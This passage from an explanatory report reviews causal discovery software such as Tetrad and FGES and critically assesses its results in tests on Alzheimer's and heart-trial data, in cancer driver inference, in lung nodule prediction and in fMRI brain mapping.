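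A result can recur across resamples and still be wrong. Ramsey and Andrews resampled fitness-tracker data 100 times and ran a relative of GFCI on each sample. It linked activity and calories in every sample, and age and heart rate in only one. But in 93 of the 100 samples, the link between activity and calories was a double-headed arrow (↔), which attributes it to an unmeasured common cause alone. It's hard to believe that activity has no effect on calories burned. If the data don't fit an assumption of the search, the search will probably make much the same error in every resample.

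### Tests by outside researchers

Shen, Ma and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and the Mayo Clinic tested Tetrad on Alzheimer's disease, whose causes they considered well understood (*Challenges and Opportunities with Causal Discovery Algorithms*, 2020). They first drew a graph of eight accepted causal links from the medical literature. In this graph, age and the APOE4 gene variant affect the protein amyloid. Amyloid affects the protein tau and the brain's use of glucose, and both of those affect the diagnosis. Education also affects the diagnosis.

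They then ran FGES and FCI on records of 1,008 people from a large Alzheimer's study, resampling 100 times. For comparison, they used structural equation modeling, a method for estimating how strong the links in a known graph are, which some researchers misuse to find the graph itself. They ran every method first without background knowledge and then with rules that forbade obvious mistakes, such as an arrow from amyloid to age.

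| Method | Precision, no knowledge | Recall, no knowledge | Precision, with rules | Recall, with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGES | 44% | 60% | 71% | 68% |
| FCI | 24% | 46% | 42% | 55% |
| Structural equation modeling | 24% | 30% | 31% | 39% |

These figures are somewhat generous, because Shen and colleagues also counted a link as correct if the program left its direction open. Part of the improvement is automatic, since a program cannot report an arrow that the user has forbidden. Even with the rules, the FGES and FCI results showed the diagnosis causing the change in tau, the reverse of the accepted order.

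Adding data from a second visit corrected that mistake in FGES's graph. Shen and colleagues took the 266 people who had returned after two years, entered each biomarker and the diagnosis once per visit, and forbade arrows from the later visit to the earlier one. The links that FGES found most often then formed a graph with only one error. This is a good result, but it required repeated measurements and much prior knowledge. The accepted graph may also be incomplete. Shen and colleagues thought that amyloid might affect the diagnosis directly. If it does, one of the links they marked as an error is correct.

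They advised using data collected over time and giving the program as much prior knowledge as possible. People who use causal discovery because they lack such knowledge can expect results closer to those in the first two columns of the table.

Gururaghavendran and Murray (2024), in *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference?*, tested what happens when a novice runs the search. They used the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project, an old heart-disease trial. Patients who regularly took their placebo pills died less often than those who did not. The pills contained no drug, so their true effect should be about zero, and the gap in death rates must come from other differences between the two groups. A good method should identify the variables a researcher must adjust for to make the gap disappear.

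Gururaghavendran and Murray ran four algorithms available in Tetrad, including FGES and FCI, on 39 variables recorded at the start of the trial. They varied the settings and background knowledge, and 17 versions of the search produced 15 different sets of variables to adjust for. Adjusting for the patients' starting characteristics removed about 36% of the bias, similar to earlier published analyses. In a more complex analysis that also allowed for changes during the trial, the variables selected by the algorithms left more bias than those chosen by the trial's experts. Only about half of the analyses were compatible with the true effect of zero.

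Some of that failure may be due to how they combined the graphs. Resampling often produced graphs with loops, which do not give a clear set of variables to adjust for. They therefore adjusted for every variable that appeared as a possible cause of pill-taking or death in at least one of 100 samples, a rule that lets in many chance findings. Still, novices who use the software have to choose some such rule themselves. Gururaghavendran and Murray advised researchers who do not know the algorithms well to use them only with an expert's help.

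### Maintenance since the grant

The Center's website still distributes both main programs free under an open-source license, though the grant has ended. Companies that want to sell customized versions can negotiate a commercial license. causal-cmd had three releases between June 2025 and January 2026. Its version numbers have matched Tetrad's since the first of these, *causal-cmd-7.6.8* (2025), so users can tell which version of the algorithms they are running. The latest, *causal-cmd-7.6.10* (2026), came out on 12 January and can also read a full covariance matrix in place of the raw data. It was still the newest on the project's *Releases* page in spring 2026.

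People at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon do most of this work, and the January release also credits a contributor from Epson. Carnegie Mellon describes the Tetrad team as small. The Department of Defense has paid for part of the team's work through Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

The documentation is out of date. The online manual for causal-cmd describes version 1.10 and lists Java 8 or higher as a requirement, but according to the Center for Causal Discovery's *causal-cmd* page, the developers built version 7.6.10 with Java 25. The current program will probably not start for someone who follows the manual and installs Java 8.

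## What did the Center find about cancer, lung disease and the brain?

Only the Center's brain project got its main results from FGES. The cancer and lung groups developed methods suited to their own data. Glymour co-wrote the brain studies but not the main cancer or lung study.

### Cancer: which alterations matter in one tumor

A tumor typically has hundreds of DNA alterations that the patient did not inherit. A few, called drivers, make the cancer grow, while most have no effect. Researchers usually look for drivers by finding genes that mutate in more tumors than chance would explain. That approach doesn't show what an alteration does, or which alterations matter in a particular patient.

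Cai, Cooper and colleagues introduced a method called tumor-specific causal inference (TCI) in *Systematic discovery of the functional impact of somatic genome alterations* (2019). For each tumor, TCI starts with a list of genes with altered DNA and a list of genes whose expression (roughly, their level of activity) is abnormal. It assigns each abnormally expressed gene exactly one cause, which is either one of the tumor's own alterations or an unspecified factor that stands for anything unmeasured, such as the influence of surrounding tissue. TCI does not have to infer the direction of causation, because it allows causation to run only from DNA to expression.

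For each possible cause, TCI multiplies the prior probability that it is responsible by a measure of how well it accounts for the abnormal expression across all the tumors in the data, including those without the alteration. The unspecified factor gets a prior probability of 10%, and the tumor's alterations share the other 90%, with less going to genes that mutate often merely because they are long or lie in a mutation-prone region. TCI then divides each product by the sum of the products for that tumor, so that the probabilities add up to one.

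Suppose a tumor has alterations in genes A and B. The prior probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for the unspecified factor, and B fits the data four times as well as either of the others. Multiplying each prior by its relative fit gives 0.6 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.1 for the unspecified factor, which correspond to probabilities of 32%, 63% and 5%. The calculation leaves out alterations that aren't in the tumor, so a rare alteration can get the highest probability if nothing else in that tumor explains the expression better.

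Cai and colleagues illustrated this with MPL, a gene involved in making blood platelets. A chain of signals called the PI3K/AKT pathway influences its expression, and an alteration in any of several genes can disturb the pathway. A tumor rarely has more than one of these alterations. The table compares TCI's results for four of the genes with those of a standard association analysis, which ranked about 17,600 altered genes.

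| Altered gene | Tumors in which TCI rated it the likeliest cause | Rank by association across all tumors | Rank by number of tumors in which its association was the strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIK3CA | 200 | 3rd | 1st |
| PTEN | 140 | 5,690th | 113th |
| AKT1 | 11 | 7,661st | 165th |
| PIK3R1 | 10 | 14,563rd | 128th |

The last column is the fairer comparison because its method, like TCI, picks one cause per tumor. TCI still did better, ranking PTEN second and the other two genes in its top ten. This result agrees with known biology, but it is a single example that Cai and colleagues chose.

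TCI also combines different kinds of alteration. Tumors often make extra copies of a whole stretch of chromosome, so neighboring genes change together and their effects are hard to separate. Small mutations, however, usually affect one gene at a time. PIK3CA has many such mutations and its neighbors have few, which helps TCI distinguish it from them.

### The genes that TCI flagged

The data came from 5,097 tumors of 16 types in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. On average, each tumor had 268 altered genes and about 2,700 abnormally expressed ones. TCI flagged an alteration if it appeared to cause at least five expression changes in the same tumor, and it flagged about 34 per tumor. It flagged each of 634 genes in more than 30 tumors and in at least a quarter of the tumors where that gene was altered.

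The 634 genes include 93 of 302 known drivers, or 31%. Cai and colleagues wrote that these genes include most known drivers, but that is true only by a looser count, which includes any driver that TCI flagged in at least one tumor (262 of the 302, or 87%). *A Bayesian Causal Inference Method for Identifying Cancer Drivers of Individual Tumors* (2016), by Cai, Lu and colleagues, applied an earlier version of the method to 4,468 tumors. That version flagged 490 genes and reportedly found 86% of known drivers, which is close to the looser count and may rest on a similar criterion. TCI cannot detect some drivers, such as BRCA1, because altering them does not change gene expression.

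The other 541 genes are candidate drivers. They include TTN and MUC16, very long genes that frequency-based methods leave off their lists of drivers because long genes collect many mutations by chance. TCI flagged both despite giving them low prior probabilities. To check that this was not due to chance, Cai and colleagues shuffled the alterations in TTN and five other commonly altered genes among the tumors, one gene at a time, after which TCI flagged none of the six.

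The shuffling shows that the associations are real, but not that they are causal. A tumor that mutates quickly is more likely to have a mutation in a long gene, and its gene expression may be abnormal for reasons other than that mutation. Shuffling would remove that kind of association as well as a causal one. Cai and colleagues guarded against another common cause, cancer type, by removing 44 genes whose abnormal expression was specific to one type and keeping a link only if it appeared in at least two.

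Researchers might use TCI to find different causes of similar tumors. Two kidney tumors shared 281 abnormally expressed genes from processes important in cancer, but only two altered genes. TCI attributed many of the shared expression changes to different alterations in the two patients. If this is correct, the patients might need different drugs, though nobody in the study received treatment based on TCI.

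### Laboratory tests of the cancer results

Another team had put a single PIK3CA mutation into breast cells and found that the expression of 1,434 genes changed. TCI had predicted 92 targets for PIK3CA mutations in breast tumors, and 12 of them were among the 1,434. If the other team measured about 20,000 genes, chance alone would produce six or seven matches, so the overlap is modest support for TCI's predictions.

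Cai and colleagues also used public data from experiments that changed the activity of single genes in cell lines. For eight frequently flagged genes, most of the predicted targets responded in several cell lines. For TTN, five of the seven predicted targets responded in the one cell line with data. The strength of this evidence depends on how many other genes also responded, because disturbing one gene can affect many.

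The team ran its own experiments on CSMD3 and ZFHX4, the fourth and twelfth most frequently flagged genes, whose roles in cancer are disputed. For each gene, the researchers chose a cell line with extra copies of it and used small RNA molecules to reduce its activity. In both lines the cells multiplied and migrated less, and reducing ZFHX4 also killed some cells. These genes seem to help sustain cancerous behavior in those cells. But the team tested each gene in only one cell line, and it measured how the cells behaved rather than the expression changes that TCI had predicted.

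The Center's grant helped pay for the study. Glymour was not an author, but Cai and colleagues thanked him and Spirtes for discussions and suggestions.

### The four-protein finding

In his 2015 Pitt Chronicle interview, Cooper announced an earlier discovery from the cancer project. An algorithm had linked cancer to mutations in four proteins that nobody had studied as a group, and biochemical experiments had confirmed that the four interact. He did not name the proteins but said a paper was forthcoming.

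In 2016, the group under Xinghua Lu, the cancer project's leader, published a result that closely fits this description. The four genes are TP53, PTK2, YWHAZ and MED1. TP53, which makes the protein p53, was already one of the best-known cancer genes, so the discovery was the connection among the four.

The method, which was different from FGES and TCI, first looked for sets of genes that were abnormally expressed together in many tumors, on the theory that one disturbed signal controlled each set. It then searched for the DNA alterations most likely to have disturbed that signal.

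Laboratory experiments showed that the four proteins form a complex that helps cells multiply, grow without attachment to a surface, and take on features that let them spread. Reducing PTK2, YWHAZ or MED1 weakened or reversed the cancerous behavior that mutant p53 had caused. This is stronger confirmation than CSMD3 and ZFHX4 received, because the experiments tested the predicted connection itself, and it comes close to what Glymour had asked of the Center. The results also suggest that drugs targeting the three partners might treat tumors with mutant p53, but the evidence comes from cells, not patients.

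### Lung disease: telling cancer from harmless nodules

Cooper described the lung project as a study of how diseases such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease start and worsen. The lung group's 2019 cancer model addressed a more practical problem, false alarms in lung cancer screening. In a large trial, screening with low-dose CT scans cut deaths from lung cancer by 20% compared with chest X-rays. But 24% of the scans were positive, and 96% of those were false alarms. Many people with harmless nodules therefore went through further scans or biopsies.

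The group trained the model on 92 smokers and former smokers from a Pittsburgh screening study, 50 with cancer and 42 with benign nodules, and tested it on another 126, of whom 44 had cancer. The variables included measurements such as nodule size and categories such as sex, so the search method had to handle both.

That method, MGM-FCI-MAX, has two steps:

1. It draws a graph without arrows, linking two variables if they remain associated when all the others are held fixed. Links between two measurements, between two categories, and between one of each have separate penalties. The program chooses the penalties that give the most stable graph when it leaves out some of the people.
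2. It tests whether linked variables become independent when only some of the others are held fixed. It removes the links that fail and works out directions for the rest, allowing for unmeasured common causes.

The first step adds some false links. In the example of the car that will not start, it would link the flat battery to the empty tank because that step holds their common effect fixed. The second step would remove that link. GFCI follows a similar plan.

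The search linked three variables directly to cancer: the number of nodules, the number of blood vessels around the nodule, and the years since the person quit smoking. The group combined these in an ordinary logistic regression, a formula that turns them into a probability of cancer.

On the 126 new people, the model had an AUC of 0.903. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The short version of the Brock model, an established predictor based on 1,871 people, had an AUC of 0.812. That difference was statistically significant. When the group considered only benign nodules under 3 cm, the usual threshold for a biopsy, the AUCs were 0.871 and 0.823, a difference that could be due to chance.

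The search may not have been essential to this accuracy. A random forest, a standard prediction method not designed to identify causes, did about as well in the training data. But it used all the variables, and three would be easier for a doctor to collect.

With a cut-off of 0.609, the model cleared 28.3% of the benign nodules and missed no cancers. The group chose that cut-off using the same test results, so the figure is probably optimistic. Forty-four cancers are also too few to show that the model is safe, since a model that missed 7% of cancers would still catch all 44 about one time in 25. The group called for a larger study that follows new patients.

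The graph is less convincing as an account of what causes lung cancer. It shows quitting smoking as an effect of cancer. Among former smokers, 44% of those with cancer had quit within two years of the scan, compared with 19% of those with benign nodules, perhaps because early symptoms had prompted the cancer patients to quit. Recent quitting therefore predicts cancer, but continuing to smoke would not reduce the risk.

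The graph also shows the number of nodules as an effect of cancer, and people with cancer had fewer of them. Taken literally, this means cancer reduces the number of nodules, which is hard to believe. The selection of participants may explain the result, since everyone in the study already had a nodule. A variable's Markov blanket includes its effects as well as its causes, so the model can predict well even if some arrows point the wrong way. The group acknowledged that the direction of a link is less reliable than its presence when there are many variables and few people.

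Glymour was not an author of this work. The model came from the leader of the lung project, but the funding statement lists several other NIH grants and not the Center's, so the model was not strictly a product of the Center's grant.

### The brain: a map of one person's cortex

Glymour led the brain project, which aimed to find how brain activity differs in people with autism or schizophrenia, partly to improve diagnosis. It used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of activity in small blocks of the brain called voxels.

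Most fMRI studies of connections between brain regions use correlations, which also link regions that affect each other only through a third one. Controlling for all the other regions avoids that error but links regions only because they influence the same third region. A causal search should avoid both errors, but earlier programs were too slow to analyze the whole cortex.

Ramsey and colleagues, including Glymour, ran FGES on about 51,000 voxels from a scan of one person at rest. They used four penalty discounts:

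| Penalty discount | Links | Share also found at a penalty discount of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 6,013 | 93% |
| 20 | 16,722 | 91% |
| 10 | 40,982 | 90% |
| 4 | 127,533 | 100% |

The last run took 14 hours on 24 nodes of a supercomputer, and lower penalties were not feasible. Its graph has about five links per voxel, and 99.8% of the links have a direction. The strongest links barely depended on the penalty, which is reassuring, but all four runs used the same scan.

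Nobody knows the true graph of a person's cortex, so the researchers could not measure accuracy as they had in simulations. They wrote that the application "only illustrates possibilities". A voxel's position can shift by millimeters between scans of the same person, so another scan would probably give a quite different graph. They hoped to use the links to group voxels into larger regions whose connections would be stable.

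Feedback is a more basic problem. Suppose that A and B influence each other, and that C influences B only through A. Holding A fixed blocks that route, but A is also a common effect of C and B, so holding it fixed creates a new association between them. C and B therefore remain associated whichever variables are held fixed, and FGES would report a direct link between them that does not exist. No method at the time could handle feedback or missing common causes with so many variables.

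In *Towards a Causome of the Brain* (2016), Sanchez-Romero, Glymour and colleagues extended the work to 60 resting scans of one person, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack. For each scan, they estimated a graph of the links across the whole cortex, but not the links' directions. The abstract does not report how well the 60 graphs agreed, which would have been a useful test. They planned to use the graphs to start looking for directions and feedback. Sanchez-Romero and others published a method for finding feedback in brain scans in 2019, after the grant had ended.

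### The autism classification

In his 2015 lecture, Glymour showed a table of results for telling autistic people from others by applying graph search to fMRI scans. The method correctly classified 99% of the autistic people and 92% of the others. The slide gives no source or number of participants, and it does not show whether the method classified new people or the same people it had learned from. This matters because a brain graph has so many possible links that some will separate two small groups by chance.

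The most likely published source is *Atypical effective connectivity of social brain networks in individuals with autism*, by Hanson, Hanson and colleagues including Ramsey and Glymour. They used behavioral tests and fMRI to investigate why autistic people have difficulty with joint attention, which means attending to the same thing as another person. The study appeared in December 2013, nine months before the Center's grant began. If it is the source, the classification was earlier work that Glymour brought to the Center.

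Even if the percentages held for new people, the method would not be accurate enough for screening. Among 1,000 people, 20 of them autistic, it would identify nearly all 20 but also wrongly label about 78 others as autistic.
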